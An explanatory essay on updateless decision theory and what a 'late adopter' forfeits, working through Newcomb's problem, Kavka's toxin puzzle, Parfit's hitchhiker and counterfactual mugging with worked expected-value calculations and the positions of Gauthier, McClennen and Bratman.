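# What an agent loses by adopting updateless decision-making only after it has learned things

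## Deciding by action and deciding by policy

Under updateless decision theory, an agent uses the probabilities it held before seeing any evidence to choose the best complete plan for responding to whatever it might observe, and then carries out that plan. Under ordinary decision theories, the agent first takes in its evidence and then picks the act that looks best given that evidence. The two procedures usually lead to the same act. They differ when someone else's conduct depends on what the agent would do in circumstances that may never arise, as with threats and predictions of people's choices.

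Few agents could start out with such a plan. A person who discovers the theory in middle age already knows a great deal, and so does an AI system that arrives at the theory by reasoning after training. By then, others may have acted on their expectations of what the agent will do. An agent that becomes updateless only after it has observed or computed relevant facts is a *late adopter*.

### Beliefs and expected utility

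A *prior* is the set of probabilities an agent assigns before seeing some evidence. A *posterior* is what the prior becomes once the agent has revised it in light of that evidence by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities. Suppose an urn holds five red balls and five white ones, and balls are drawn without being put back. The prior probability that the first ball is red is 1/2. If it is red, four of the remaining nine balls are red, so the posterior probability that the next ball is red is 4/9. After a second red ball, the probability that the third is red is 3/8. Whether a probability counts as a prior or a posterior depends on which evidence is meant, so 4/9 is a posterior with respect to the first draw and a prior with respect to the second.

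Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines the expected utility of an act as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Its example is a student who concludes that he should not study for an exam because studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. He overlooks that studying changes his probability of passing. Suppose passing has a utility of 100 for him and failing 0, the effort of studying reduces his utility by 10, and studying raises his chance of passing from 40% to 80%. Then studying has an expected utility of 80 − 10 = 70, and not studying has an expected utility of 40.

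So the probabilities have to depend on the act, but decision theorists disagree about how. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act that would bring about the best results, and holds fixed the probability of everything the act cannot influence. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it chooses the act with the highest expected utility, given that it performs that act, and so treats the act as evidence even about things the act cannot influence.

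### Newcomb's problem

*Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced philosophers to the case on which the two theories disagree. The case involves a *predictor*, an agent that forecasts another's choice and acts on the forecast. Nozick's predictor has an excellent record of forecasting people's choices. In the usual version, you face a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and you may take the opaque box alone or both. The opaque box holds $1 million if the predictor forecast that you would take only that box, and it is empty if the predictor forecast that you would take both. The forecast has already been made, and nothing you do now can change the contents.

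| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, because doing so adds $1,000 whatever the chance that the opaque box is full. An evidential decision theorist lets that chance vary with the act. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box has an expected value of $990,000 and taking both has one of $11,000. She would take one box at any accuracy above 50.05%.

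Philosophers still disagree about how many boxes to take. In a 2020 survey of the profession, 39.0% favoured taking both and 31.2% favoured taking one, according to the article *Newcomb's problem* on Kris Yotam's wiki. People who take both boxes end up poorer, which defenders of that choice usually explain by saying that the problem rewards irrationality. But some of them concede, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a rational person who knew the problem was coming would cultivate a disposition to take one box, so that the predictor would forecast it. On this view, it is rational to acquire the disposition but irrational to act on it. The two camps can therefore agree about what to do before the prediction while disagreeing about what to do after it.

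### From acts to policies

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an act to each possible observation, like a lookup table with one row per observation. With two possible observations and two possible acts, there are four policies, and the number grows very quickly as more observations and acts are added.

Updateless decision theory ranks the tables. Let P0 be the agent's prior, let w range over the possible worlds (complete ways things might be), and let u(w, π) be the utility that results in world w if the agent follows policy π. The value of the policy is

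V(π) = Σ_w P0(w) · u(w, π).

An updateless agent finds the policy π that makes V(π) largest. When an observation arrives, the agent looks up the row of π for that observation and takes the act listed there, leaving the weights P0(w) unchanged. An *updateful* agent instead uses the observation to replace P0 with a posterior, then uses the posterior to choose a single act.

An agent that never revises its weights still takes its evidence into account, as cousin_it (2010) explained in *Another attempt to explain UDT*. When you choose what to do given what you know, your choice ordinarily doesn't affect worlds in which you know something else. Those worlds add the same constant to every option, so you can leave them out of the comparison.

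The algebra supports his claim. Suppose the utility in each world depends only on what the policy prescribes for the observation the agent makes in that world. The sum V(π) then splits into one part per observation, and the agent can maximise each part separately. Dividing the part for observation o by the constant P0(o) gives the expected utility under the posterior after o. An updateless agent drawing balls from the urn will therefore predict red with probability 1/2, then 4/9, then 3/8, as a Bayesian would, because a table with those entries has the best average score over all the orders in which the balls might come out.

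The supposition fails when u(w, π) depends on a row of the table that the agent never reaches in w. This happens when a predictor in one world acts on a forecast of what the agent would do in another. In the best-known case, counterfactual mugging, a predictor asks the agent for money after a coin has landed against the agent. Had the coin landed the other way, the predictor would have paid the agent, but only if the agent was the sort that hands over the money when the coin lands against it. The parts of the sum can then no longer be maximized separately, and the best policy can contain an act that looks like a loss when judged by the posterior.

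### Where the theory came from

The idea, which was only later called "updateless", goes back to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong (dated 13 August 2009 in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*). Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, which has access to its own source code S and to a string X that records all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. Any program that calls S on X will receive Y, and Dai proposed treating the physical universe as such a program, or as a list of them if the agent is unsure which universe it inhabits. For each possible Y, the algorithm estimates how the programs on its list would run, and it returns the Y with the highest expected utility. It never updates on X by removing the programs that conflict with it and rescaling the probabilities of the rest.

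Dai relied on a component he called a "mathematical intuition subroutine" for the estimates, but did not specify how it would work. An agent can rarely calculate everything that follows from its own source code, so it faces *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about the result of a computation it has not carried out. The formula for V(π) above leaves out this uncertainty because it assumes the agent knows what each policy would lead to in each world.

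This first version, now known as UDT1 or UDT 1.0, searches for the best output to the input it received. Dai had assumed that choosing each output this way would produce the best overall policy. In February 2010 he published what looked like a counterexample. Two copies of an agent receive the labels 1 and 2, each must answer A or B, and each earns $10 only if the answers differ. The copies reason identically, and Dai could find nothing in UDT1 that would make them treat the labels differently. If they instead choose a whole table that assigns an answer to each label, they can choose "A on 1, B on 2", one of the four possible tables, which earns each copy $10.

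The Alignment Forum's entry on updateless decision theory describes a variant with a coin. The agent sees how the coin landed and chooses between $10 and $20, but it gets nothing unless its choice matches the one a simulation shows it would have made had the coin landed the other way. An agent running UDT1 will choose $10 if it is more than two-thirds sure that its counterpart would choose $10 and regards that choice as independent of its own. The agent can therefore end up choosing $10 whichever way the coin lands, because it expects its counterpart to do the same, even though choosing $20 in both cases would pay more.

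Dai's fix, UDT1.1, is to choose the table first. McAllister formalizes both versions in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. In UDT1, the agent receives X and computes an expected utility for each output Y. In UDT1.1, it computes an expected utility for every mapping f from inputs to outputs, without reference to any input, selects the best one, f\*, and returns f\*(X) when it receives X. In the coin case, it compares "always $10", "always $20" and the two mixed tables, which pay nothing, and chooses "always $20". The formula for V(π) describes UDT1.1, and "updateless" from here on means choosing by policy in this sense.

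### Changing one's mind without learning anything surprising

An agent that chooses act by act can act against its own earlier wishes. In the evening, you want to get up early and make a good start on the day. When the alarm rings, you prefer a few more minutes of sleep, even though nothing unexpected has happened overnight. The Alignment Forum entry calls this *dynamic inconsistency*: an agent given the chance to commit early would sometimes strictly prefer a different choice from the one it would make in the moment.

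With the alarm clock the cause lies in how people discount the future. Suppose someone divides the value of a reward by the number of weeks she must wait for it. She is then indifferent between $100 in one week and $200 in two. Push both dates back by a year and the $200 is worth nearly twice as much to her as the $100, but let the dates creep up until they are half a week and a week and a half away and she prefers the $100. (Someone who takes off the same percentage for every week of waiting never reverses in this way.)

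The everyday remedy is *precommitment*, an arrangement made in advance that removes a later option or makes it less attractive. For example, you might put your alarm clock across the room or promise to meet a friend at seven.

Evidence can produce the same conflict as discounting, even in an agent whose tastes never change. The entry illustrates this with a threat. Alice announces that if Bob steals from her, she will hunt him down and beat him up. Bob steals a small amount anyway. Revenge would now leave Alice worse off, so under CDT and the standard game theory that builds on it, she should not retaliate. Yet Bob would probably not have stolen from a person who carries out such threats. Game theorists normally rule out plans that a player would not want to carry out when the time came, a requirement they call subgame perfection. Updateless decision theory drops this requirement, and Alice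 does well to be someone who follows through, provided that thieves seldom test her.

An updateful Alice who foresaw this would try to commit herself before Bob decided. An updateless Alice would not need to, because she already acts as though she had made every commitment she would have wanted to make. The difference matters in practice for AI systems because, according to the entry, a dynamically inconsistent system has an incentive to modify itself, and self-modification is risky.

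### Forfeited value

All of this favours being updateless from the start. To measure what a late adopter misses, let π\* be the policy with the highest V, and let π_L describe how the late adopter in fact behaves over its whole career, its conduct before the change included. Its *forfeited value* is

F = V(π\*) − V(π_L),

with both terms taken by the original prior P0. The term is a piece of bookkeeping adopted here for convenience, and decision theorists do not use it as a standard measure. Since no policy beats π\* by P0, F is never negative. It is an *ex ante* quantity, judged from before the evidence arrived, and so says nothing about how lucky a particular agent turns out to be.

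Suppose that Alice loses 100 units of value when Bob robs her and another 300 if she takes revenge, and that Bob would rob a lenient Alice in 50 of 100 equally likely worlds but a vengeful one in only 2. The expected value of leniency is then −50 and that of vengefulness is −8, so an Alice who is lenient all her life loses 42 more on average than one who is always vengeful. If Bob knows Alice to be lenient and she adopts the vengeful policy only on the day he robs her, she is robbed as often as the lenient Alice and also takes revenge every time. Her expected value is −200, which is 192 worse than if she had always been vengeful. If she were instead drawing balls from an urn, with nobody forecasting her answers, she could switch to deciding by policy before the first draw or between any two draws and lose nothing, as long as she had been predicting like a good Bayesian all along.

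Alice's figures assume that there is only one theft, that there are no later thieves to influence, and that she returns to the prior she held before the theft. Which earlier state of belief a late adopter ought to return to is disputed. But the two cases already differ enough to raise the general question of when and how an agent that changes late can obtain what an early adopter would have had.

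## The toxin puzzle: rewards for intentions formed in advance

The toxin puzzle is a thought experiment about a prize for having an intention. The agent wins if she has the intention at a particular moment, and she learns whether she has won before the time comes to act on it.

### The billionaire's offer

Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) describes an eccentric billionaire who puts a vial of toxin in front of you. Drinking it would make you painfully ill for a day but would not endanger your life or do lasting harm. The billionaire will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that you have every reason to trust will detect whether you have the intention. Whether you get the money will be settled by 10 a.m., and nothing you do in the afternoon can change that. You are free to change your mind and not drink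 the toxin.

Suppose you would pay $10,000 to avoid the illness. The possible results then have the same pattern as those in Newcomb's problem.

| | You drink | You do not drink |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner finds the intention | $990,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Scanner finds no intention | −$10,000 | $0 |

Whatever the scanner found, you are $10,000 better off if you don't drink.

You cannot intend tonight to drink the toxin while planning to drop that intention in the morning. Kavka writes that someone with this plan at most intends to intend. The contract also rules out precommitments that would solve the problem, such as signing away all your assets or hiring a hitman to kill you if you fail to drink, along with hypnosis and deliberate forgetting.

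Kavka also rules out the reasoning that gets an evidential decision theorist the million in Newcomb's problem. If earlier recipients of the offer had won the money if and only if they later drank the toxin, you might treat drinking as evidence that you had won. But in his story, either you are the first person to receive the offer or past winners drank less often than past losers. In any case, you can check your bank balance before it is time to drink.

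### Why the intention seems out of reach

By tomorrow afternoon, drinking the toxin will do nothing but make you ill for a day, so you will have good reason not to drink it. If you are rational and expect to stay rational, you can predict tonight that you will not drink. You cannot intend to do what you are convinced you will not do. The scanner therefore finds no intention at midnight and you get no money, even though you would gladly have accepted the illness in exchange for it.

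Kavka traces the difficulty to the nature of intentions, which he takes to be dispositions to act that are based on reasons for acting, meaning features of the act or its consequences that the agent values. If intentions were instead commands you gave yourself, you could give the command at midnight. The million dollars is a reason to have the intention but not a reason to drink. On his view, people cannot intend at will, just as they cannot believe at will. A prize for believing that it is raining would not help you believe it on a dry day. When the reasons for intending differ from the reasons for acting, he concludes, the agent must give up rational action, rational intention, or some other part of her rationality, such as her correct belief that she can have the money without drinking.

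The premise most open to attack is that a person can base an intention only on reasons for the act itself. Several philosophers have objected, as *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* notes, that people can form intentions, sometimes rationally, to gain the benefits of forming them. In *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, Mintoff gives an everyday parallel. Someone offers you $30 now if you will mow his lawn while he is away for the next ten weeks. You can sincerely agree and take the money, and nobody would call you irrational for mowing the lawn afterwards, even though it wouldn't have been worth the effort before you agreed. The parallel is imperfect because the lawn's owner is relying on you, whereas the billionaire does not care whether you drink. Still, it makes Kavka's conclusion look less like a general truth about intentions.

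### Gauthier's case for drinking

David Gauthier argued that a rational person can form the intention to drink the toxin because it would be rational for her to drink it. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he starts from a story adapted from Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and her neighbour's a week later. Each would do better if they harvested both crops together, but the farmer is about to retire to Florida, where her reputation at home won't matter. Once her neighbour has helped her, helping him in return would only leave her worse off. If she considers only the future consequences of her choice, she won't do it. Her neighbour knows this, so he doesn't help her, and each harvests alone. He would help if she sincerely assured him that she would return the help, but she can't do so when she knows she will have sufficient reason not to return it.

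Gauthier thinks she deliberates in the wrong way. He judges a way of deliberating by its whole effect on how well a person's life goes, including the effect of the acts it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance. When the time comes to carry out a commitment, she should compare how well her life will go if she keeps it with how well it would have gone had she never made it. She should keep it if her life will go at least as well. Otherwise, the commitment was foolish, and she is free to do whatever is now best.

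The agent should compare keeping her commitment with having made no commitment, not with having made the best possible one. Suppose she offers $100 for something the owner would have sold for $50. She should still pay if it is worth $100 to her. If she felt free to withdraw whenever she learned she could have got a better deal, nobody could rely on her offers.

On this view, the agent checks her account on the afternoon after the billionaire's visit. If the money is there, she compares a million dollars and a day's illness with no million and no illness, and she drinks the toxin. At midnight she can foresee that she will drink it, so she can form the intention. If the scanner malfunctions and the account is empty, drinking would leave her worse off than if she had never formed the intention, so she pours the toxin away.

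Gauthier supports this verdict by imagining that the donor would accept a mechanical proof of your intention. You would spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in your mouth and a time lock set to release the toxin in the morning. Most people would put up with that for a million dollars, and deciding to drink wins the same money without the night on the couch. Some people think it mad to drink, but Gauthier replies that it is "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin."

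Gauthier's critics can accept that being that sort of person is beneficial and still deny that drinking is rational, much as some defenders of taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem approve of the disposition to take one. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, rejects the step from a rational intention to a rational act, both in Gauthier's version and in one that treats the intention as a promise to oneself. Gauthier grants that his opponents' position is consistent, but he objects that it leaves a rational person having to outwit her own rationality to get what she wants, and he thinks a theory without this consequence is better. The two sides disagree about whether to assess each act on its own or to assess ways of deliberating first and then judge each act by the deliberation that leads to it.

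### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen reached a similar position through his theory of *resolute choice*. A resolute agent adopts a plan and follows it, even where she would have chosen otherwise without it. A *sophisticated* agent predicts what she will prefer later and adopts only plans that she will then want to carry out, so she gets nothing from the billionaire.

According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, McClennen requires that a person be able to defend her plan both when she makes it and when she carries it out. Her defence is that coordinating with her later self saves resources she values at both times. Gauthier's couch illustrates how this defence could apply to the toxin puzzle. Both at midnight and in the afternoon, the agent prefers resolve to paying for restraints. In the afternoon, however, she can also compare drinking the toxin with keeping the million and not drinking,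 and drinking is worse. To defend drinking, a resolute agent has to set this option aside on the ground that no plan she could have adopted at midnight included it.

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) describe a stricter version of the idea, called "strong resolution", in which only the agent's ranking of the options when she formed the resolution counts. The notes object that this leaves too little room for agency at the time of action and makes the person resemble a machine locked into its plan. The same objection can be made to an updateless agent, since she never revises the weights by which she chose her policy. However, she can give her table separate rows for a full bank account and an empty one. She would have to drink with an empty account only if the scanner required an intention to drink whatever happens.

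### Bratman's objection

Michael Bratman agrees that plans have some authority over later choices. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (Bratman, 1992), he argues that people need plans because they have little time to deliberate and must coordinate with others and with their own future conduct. Constant reconsideration would defeat both purposes. Suppose you have decided to go to the theatre and find on arrival that the tickets cost more than you expected. Had you known, you might have chosen a concert. It can still be reasonable to go in without reopening the question, if reopening it would lose you more in time and disrupted arrangements than you would gain by switching. Bratman judges habits of reconsideration by their long-run results, and considers it reasonable to keep an intention when a good habit leads you to keep it.

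This reasoning does not support drinking the toxin. Reconsidering takes a moment and saves you a day's illness. Drinking after you see this would be a form of what the philosopher J. J. C. Smart called rule worship, which is following a rule because it is generally useful, even when you can see that breaking it would do more good. In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (2005), Bratman speaks of "policy worship" and holds that a person's ranking of her options at the time of action normally overrides a policy she adopted earlier.

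Bratman makes an exception for temptation. Suppose you have a policy of drinking one glass of wine at dinner, because a second would spoil your evening's work. When offered a second, you briefly prefer to drink it. Bratman thinks you can rationally refuse if you know you would later regret accepting and be glad to have refused. Planning involves identifying with how you will see things later, so the expected regret undermines your passing preference. He had developed this no-regret condition in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (Bratman, 1999) as an alternative to both resolution and sophistication.

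The condition gives different results for the wine and the toxin. Someone who had won the million dollars and then left the vial alone would end the day with both the money and her health. She would have nothing to regret, and so she has no reason to drink. Since she can foresee this at midnight, she cannot form the intention to drink, as Kavka argued, and she never gets the million.

A defender of drinking can reply that by the afternoon the toxin drinker has learned nothing about the illness that she had not already weighed at midnight, whereas you learn the price of the tickets when you arrive at the theatre. She may therefore be refusing to reopen a settled question rather than worshipping a rule. This reply explains why she need not reconsider, but it gives her no reason to drink if she does reconsider. Bratman confined his view to the rationality of reflective planners like human beings.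 In 1992 he conjectured that a less restricted theory, of the kind he associated with McClennen, might better suit AI researchers specifying the architecture of a planner with limited resources.

### Parfit's hitchhiker and the deadline

Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, replaces the scanner with a person who wants payment. You are stranded in the desert without cash. A selfish driver stops and offers to take you to town if you will withdraw $1,000 there and pay him. He reads faces very well, and he will drive you only if he foresees that you will pay. Once you reach town, he cannot make you pay.

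Once in town, a causal decision theorist would keep her money, since paying cannot cause a rescue that has already happened. An evidential decision theorist would keep hers too, because she already knows she is safe and paying would give her no further evidence of it. The driver foresees this and leaves both of them in the desert. An updateless agent compares being rescued and having to pay with being left to die, and chooses the policy of paying, so the driver takes her to town.

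To get the reward in either case, an agent must already be disposed at the deadline to drink the toxin or pay the driver later. The deadline for the toxin is midnight, and for the hitchhiker it is the moment the driver decides whether to take her. Suppose a stranded causal decision theorist comes to accept updateless decision theory. She gets her lift if she does so before the driver stops, but if he has already driven off, she can only hope for another driver. If a driver who wrongly judged that she would pay has already brought her to town, paying him costs her $1,000 and gets her nothing she doesn't already have.

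A hitchhiker who decides to pay only after the driver picks her up can still be rescued if the driver could foresee that decision. He might notice that she is the kind of person who will think it through on the road and conclude that she ought to pay. Kavka's scanner, however, detects only an intention that is present at midnight. Someone who first becomes updateless at 11 a.m., finds her account empty and drinks anyway ends up $10,000 down. The best policy would have brought her $990,000, so she forfeits $1 million, compared with the $990,000 she would have forfeited by leaving the vial alone.

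### When a commitment turns out badly

Gauthier's rule and updateless decision theory agree about the toxin and the hitchhiker, but they disagree when chance is involved. Gauthier adds a gamble to the harvest story. If the two farmers help each other, the first farmer gets 8 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, for an expected value of 6.4. If she harvests alone, she gets 5. Her neighbour gets 10 if she returns his help, 0 if she does not, and 9 if they work separately. A promise to return his help only if she is lucky is worth just 8 to him, so he would refuse it, and she needs to give an unconditional assurance.

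An updateless farmer would give the assurance and keep it even when she was unlucky. Under Gauthier's rule, an unlucky farmer may break her word, because keeping it would leave her with 0 when she would have had 5 without the commitment. The neighbour can foresee this, so he stays at home and the farmer loses 1.4 in expected value.

Gauthier had earlier defended keeping such commitments. He gave up that view because it would have a person continue a course of action after learning that it had failed to serve her aims. *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001) illustrates the earlier view with a case in which you have made yourself into someone who ignores threats, and your companion on a desert island threatens to blow you both up unless you hand over a coconut. Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational to refuse, even knowing that you would die. His revised theory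 still lets an agent carry out an individual threat at a loss, as when a firm retaliates against a rival's price cut, if she expects to come out ahead from her policy as a whole. It does not let her carry out a threat that would lose her more than everything the policy has brought her or may yet bring.

The toxin drinker is ill but has her million dollars, and the hitchhiker has to hand over $1,000 but is alive. Each has her loss and her gain in the same world, so she can see that she is better off than she would have been without the commitment. The unlucky farmer has her loss in one world, but the gain that made her assurance worth giving is in another, where she was lucky.

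## Whether to pay in counterfactual mugging after seeing the coin

Unlike the unlucky farmer, whose neighbour helped her because she had given an assurance, the agent in counterfactual mugging has promised nothing and received nothing when asked for money. Nesov (2009) described the case in *Counterfactual Mugging*, a few months before Dai proposed updateless decision theory.

A predictor called Omega tells you that it tossed a fair coin and you lost. It asks you for $100. If you had won, it would have given you a prize, but only if it predicted that you would pay the $100 if you lost. Omega is completely honest, you will never meet it again, and your decision will affect nothing else. You hadn't heard of the game before the toss. If you had, you could have signed a contract to pay someone else $1,000 if you ever refused to give Omega the $100. Nesov also stipulates that the coin lands the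 same way in almost every branch of a quantum universe, so you can't console yourself with the thought that another version of you is collecting the prize.

According to a comment under Nesov's post, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported a similar puzzle in 2007, about a traveller in ancient Greece who meets either a beggar or a god every day. If gods reward travellers who would have been generous to a beggar, giving to beggars is an ordinary investment, because the traveller may meet a god the next day. Nesov's version happens only once, so an agent who loses the coin toss has no later encounter in which paying could be rewarded.

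### What each policy is worth before the toss

Nesov set the prize at $10,000. Many later versions make it $1,000, which gives these results if Omega never errs.

| | You lose the toss | You win the toss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy of paying | −$100 | $1,000 | $450 |
| Policy of refusing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Paying yields an average of ½ × (−100) + ½ × 1,000 = 450, so an agent who could bind herself before the toss would agree to pay. This holds for an evidential decision theorist, and for a causal one as long as Omega has not yet examined her, because her commitment can then affect what Omega finds.

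Causal and evidential decision theorists who haven't committed to paying in advance will both refuse once they see that they have lost the toss, just as both would keep their money after reaching town in Parfit's hitchhiker. They already know that they have lost, so paying can neither bring about the prize nor be a sign that it is coming. An updateless agent still gives the two outcomes of the toss equal weight, so she pays.

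### How accurate the predictor has to be

Suppose instead that Omega forecasts correctly with probability q, whether you would pay or refuse. If you would pay, you lose $100 in half the cases and receive $1,000 with probability q in the other half. If you would refuse, you never lose anything, and when you win the toss you receive $1,000 by mistake with probability 1 − q. The two policies are worth

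V(pay) = −50 + 500q and V(refuse) = 500(1 − q).

If the predictor is right with probability q, the expected value of paying exceeds that of refusing by −50 + 500(2q − 1) dollars, which is positive if q exceeds 0.55. At q = 0.9, for example, the expected value is $400 for paying and $50 for refusing.

Paying is the better policy only if Omega's accuracy q exceeds 1/2 + c/(2b), where c is the amount Omega asks for and b is the prize. In Nesov's version, Omega asks for $100 and the prize is $10,000, so the threshold is 50.5%. A prize of $200 would raise it to 75%, and with a prize of $100, paying is never better, even if Omega is infallible. Discussions of the case often say that any prediction better than chance is enough, but this is true only if the prize is large enough relative to c. Some prize is large enough for any q above one half, but it has to be very large when q is barely above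 one half.

The calculation also assumes that Omega is equally good at recognizing payers and refusers. With these stakes, being a payer has the higher expected value only if payers are more than ten percentage points likelier than refusers to get the prize after winning. If 80% of people would pay, a predictor that forecasts payment for everyone is right 80% of the time, but payers get the prize no more often than refusers. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) avoids this complication in Newcomb's problem by requiring the same accuracy for one-boxers and two-boxers.

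### The case for refusing

Once you have seen the coin, your probability of having lost is 1, so by your current beliefs you lose $100 if you pay and nothing if you refuse. The same would be true each time if Omega kept coming back to ask for another $100 over the same toss.

Someone who refuses to pay can accept everything in the table. She can agree that a binding contract would have been worth signing, and even regret not having had the chance. But she denies that the contract's value gives her a reason to act as though she had signed it. One commenter on Nesov's post made a similar reply to the argument that winning and losing are equally probable. He said that they were equally probable, but Omega has already tossed the coin and he lost.

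Gauthier's revised rule, which released the unlucky farmer, also permits refusing to pay Omega. Someone who intended beforehand to pay and then lost the toss would end up $100 worse off by paying than if she had never formed the intention, so she may drop it.

Other commenters raised the stakes to see how far a payer would go. In one version, Omega would have explained how to build a safe artificial general intelligence had the coin landed the other way, but it now asks you to murder 15 people. At least one commenter said he would do it. Another objected that anyone who seems to be facing this choice has more likely gone insane. That is sensible, but it doesn't settle what to do if you are sane and Omega is telling the truth. An opponent of paying would object to the murders for the same reason she objects to paying in the smaller case, which is that the harm would be real while the benefit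 meant to justify it would never exist.

Another objection involves a second predictor, whom the commenters call No-mega. He never asks for money and gives $1,000 to people who would have refused Omega. Suppose you will meet No-mega with probability p and otherwise play Omega's game. The policy of paying is then worth $450(1 − p) and the policy of refusing is worth $1,000p, so paying is better only if p is below 9/29, or about 31%.

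An updateless agent pays Omega only if her prior made No-mega much less likely than Omega. She can't dismiss No-mega because Omega is the one standing in front of her, since she doesn't revise the weights in her prior when Omega turns up. Such a prior seems reasonable, because a predictor who rewards people for refusing an offer he never makes is stranger than one who makes the offer.

### The case for paying

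The simplest argument for paying appeals to consistency. Before the toss, you would have wanted to pay if you lost. Your preferences have not changed since, and you have learned nothing that should surprise you, because you would have known you might lose. If you refuse, you act against a plan you would have approved with this situation in mind. The argument resembles the defence of drinking Kavka's toxin, except that the toxin drinker already has her million dollars when she drinks.

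A second argument compares how payers and refusers do as groups. If Omega plays with 1,000 people who would pay, about 500 lose $100 each and about 500 win $1,000 each, so the group gains around $450,000. A group of 1,000 refusers gains nothing. The refusers can reply that none of the payers who lost $100 got anything in return.

Commenters on *Counterfactual Mugging* often argue for paying in terms of character. Suppose Omega tells you that you won the toss but get nothing, because it predicted that you would have refused to pay if you had lost. You would wish you had been the sort of person who pays. Since you might as easily have won as lost, you should want to be that sort of person, and that sort of person pays when she loses. Another commenter asked how much of this argument depends on the human tendency to form habits and how much is a matter of definition, since someone who doesn't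 pay on losing isn't the sort of person who pays on losing. If it is a matter of definition, being that sort of person does entail paying, but a refuser can then deny that she should want to be that sort of person. She may have wanted to be one before the toss, but she has no reason to want it now that she has lost.

The same discussion includes a more everyday example. A sweepstakes company is selling 100 lottery tickets at $100 each, and one of them will win $10,000. By the time it reaches your house, it has sold 98 tickets without a winner, so one of the last two must win. You are out, and your neighbour Bob buys one for you with his own money. It loses. Several people thought you should pay Bob back, because the ticket was worth about $5,000 when he bought it. But Bob is a friend whose help you may want again, and he spent $100 on your behalf. Unlike Omega, he would not have withheld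 the $10,000 if he had predicted that you wouldn't repay him. Omega has done nothing for you, and the intuition that you owe the money is much weaker without a friendship or a $100 expense to repay.

You can also see paying as an agreement between the version of you that wins the toss and the version that loses. Before the toss, you don't know which you will be, and you would gladly have the loser give up $100 so that the winner gets $1,000. Insurance is similar, in that people whose houses don't burn down pay for those whose houses do. But an insurer collects the premium before anyone knows whose house will burn, whereas Omega collects the $100 only from people who have already learned that they have nothing to claim.

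Refusing is harder to defend in a symmetrical version of the game. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks you for $100, then gives you $1,000 if you would have paid had it landed the other way. People who would pay in both cases always end up $900 ahead, and people who would never pay always end up with nothing. But a refuser can treat this as a different problem, because here, as in Newcomb's problem, people are rewarded in the same world in which they make the choice. An evidential decision theorist could pay because her paying is a sign that she would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. So the symmetrical game shows that never paying can be costly, but not that someone who is certain to get nothing in return should pay.

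### By whose beliefs there is a loss

The two sides agree on the arithmetic. A policy of refusing forfeits an expected $450 by the probabilities you would have assigned before the toss. Once you have seen the coin, by your new probabilities, paying costs you $100 and refusing costs nothing. Whether you lose by refusing therefore depends on which probabilities you use.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that decision theorists often claim one theory outperforms another without saying what it means to perform well. He proposes imagining that a decision theory is enforced on a whole population and comparing the average results. If the population is everyone for whom Omega tosses a coin, and the enforcement comes before Omega makes its forecasts, payers do better by an average of $450 per person. If the population is everyone who has just lost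 the toss, payers do worse by $100 per person. A clear metric would stop the two sides from talking past each other, but they would still have to agree on the population.

The case for paying depends on the premise that an act can be justified by the policy it belongs to, with the policy judged by the probabilities the agent had before she saw the coin. A refuser rejects this and holds instead that an agent should give no weight to a possibility she knows did not happen, which a payer rejects. Neither premise follows from the facts of the game. A refuser who cares only about what might still be true given her evidence has consistent preferences. It doesn't prove her wrong to point out that the policy of paying has an expected value of $450, because that figure includes a prize she knows she will not get.

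An agent who pays isn't mistaken about the coin. If a bystander offered her an even bet on how it had landed, she would bet on the side she had just seen, as an updateless agent does with the balls in the urn. The equal weights represent how much each outcome of the toss counts in her choice of policy, so she can use them without doubting what she saw.

Someone who has only read about counterfactual mugging can decide now to pay, and her present beliefs support that decision, because she has not seen a losing coin and would be as likely to win as to lose if she ever met Omega. An agent who first considers such offers when Omega is already asking her to pay lacks that support. To pay on updateless grounds, she must go back to probabilities she no longer holds, for the sake of a prize she knows she will not receive. Even by those earlier probabilities, paying is worthwhile only if Omega's forecast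 would have taken account of her late change of mind. If Omega used a digit of pi instead of a coin, she would also have to decide whether to treat a settled arithmetical fact as though it could have been different.

### Whether you might be the simulation

One argument for paying does not require you to be updateless. Omega may have to simulate you to find out what you would do if you lost. The simulated person also hears Omega say that she has lost, so when you hear it, you can't be sure whether you really have lost or are a simulation that Omega is running because the real you has won.

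If you are the simulation, handing over the $100 causes the real you to receive $1,000. If you are the real person, it costs you $100. If your probability of being the simulation is s, paying is worth 1,000s − 100(1 − s) dollars, which is positive if s exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. If Omega runs one simulation when you win the toss and none when you lose, s is 1/2 and paying is worth $450, the same as the policy of paying was worth before the toss. A causal decision theorist who updates on all her evidence can therefore pay, because she thinks paying may bring about the prize.

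This argument assumes that a simulated person cares about money that will go to the original. A simulation that cared only about its own brief existence would have no reason to pay. The argument also assumes that Omega sometimes states falsehoods to the people it simulates. If it never does, then anyone it tells that she has lost really has lost, so she can't be a simulation that exists because she won.

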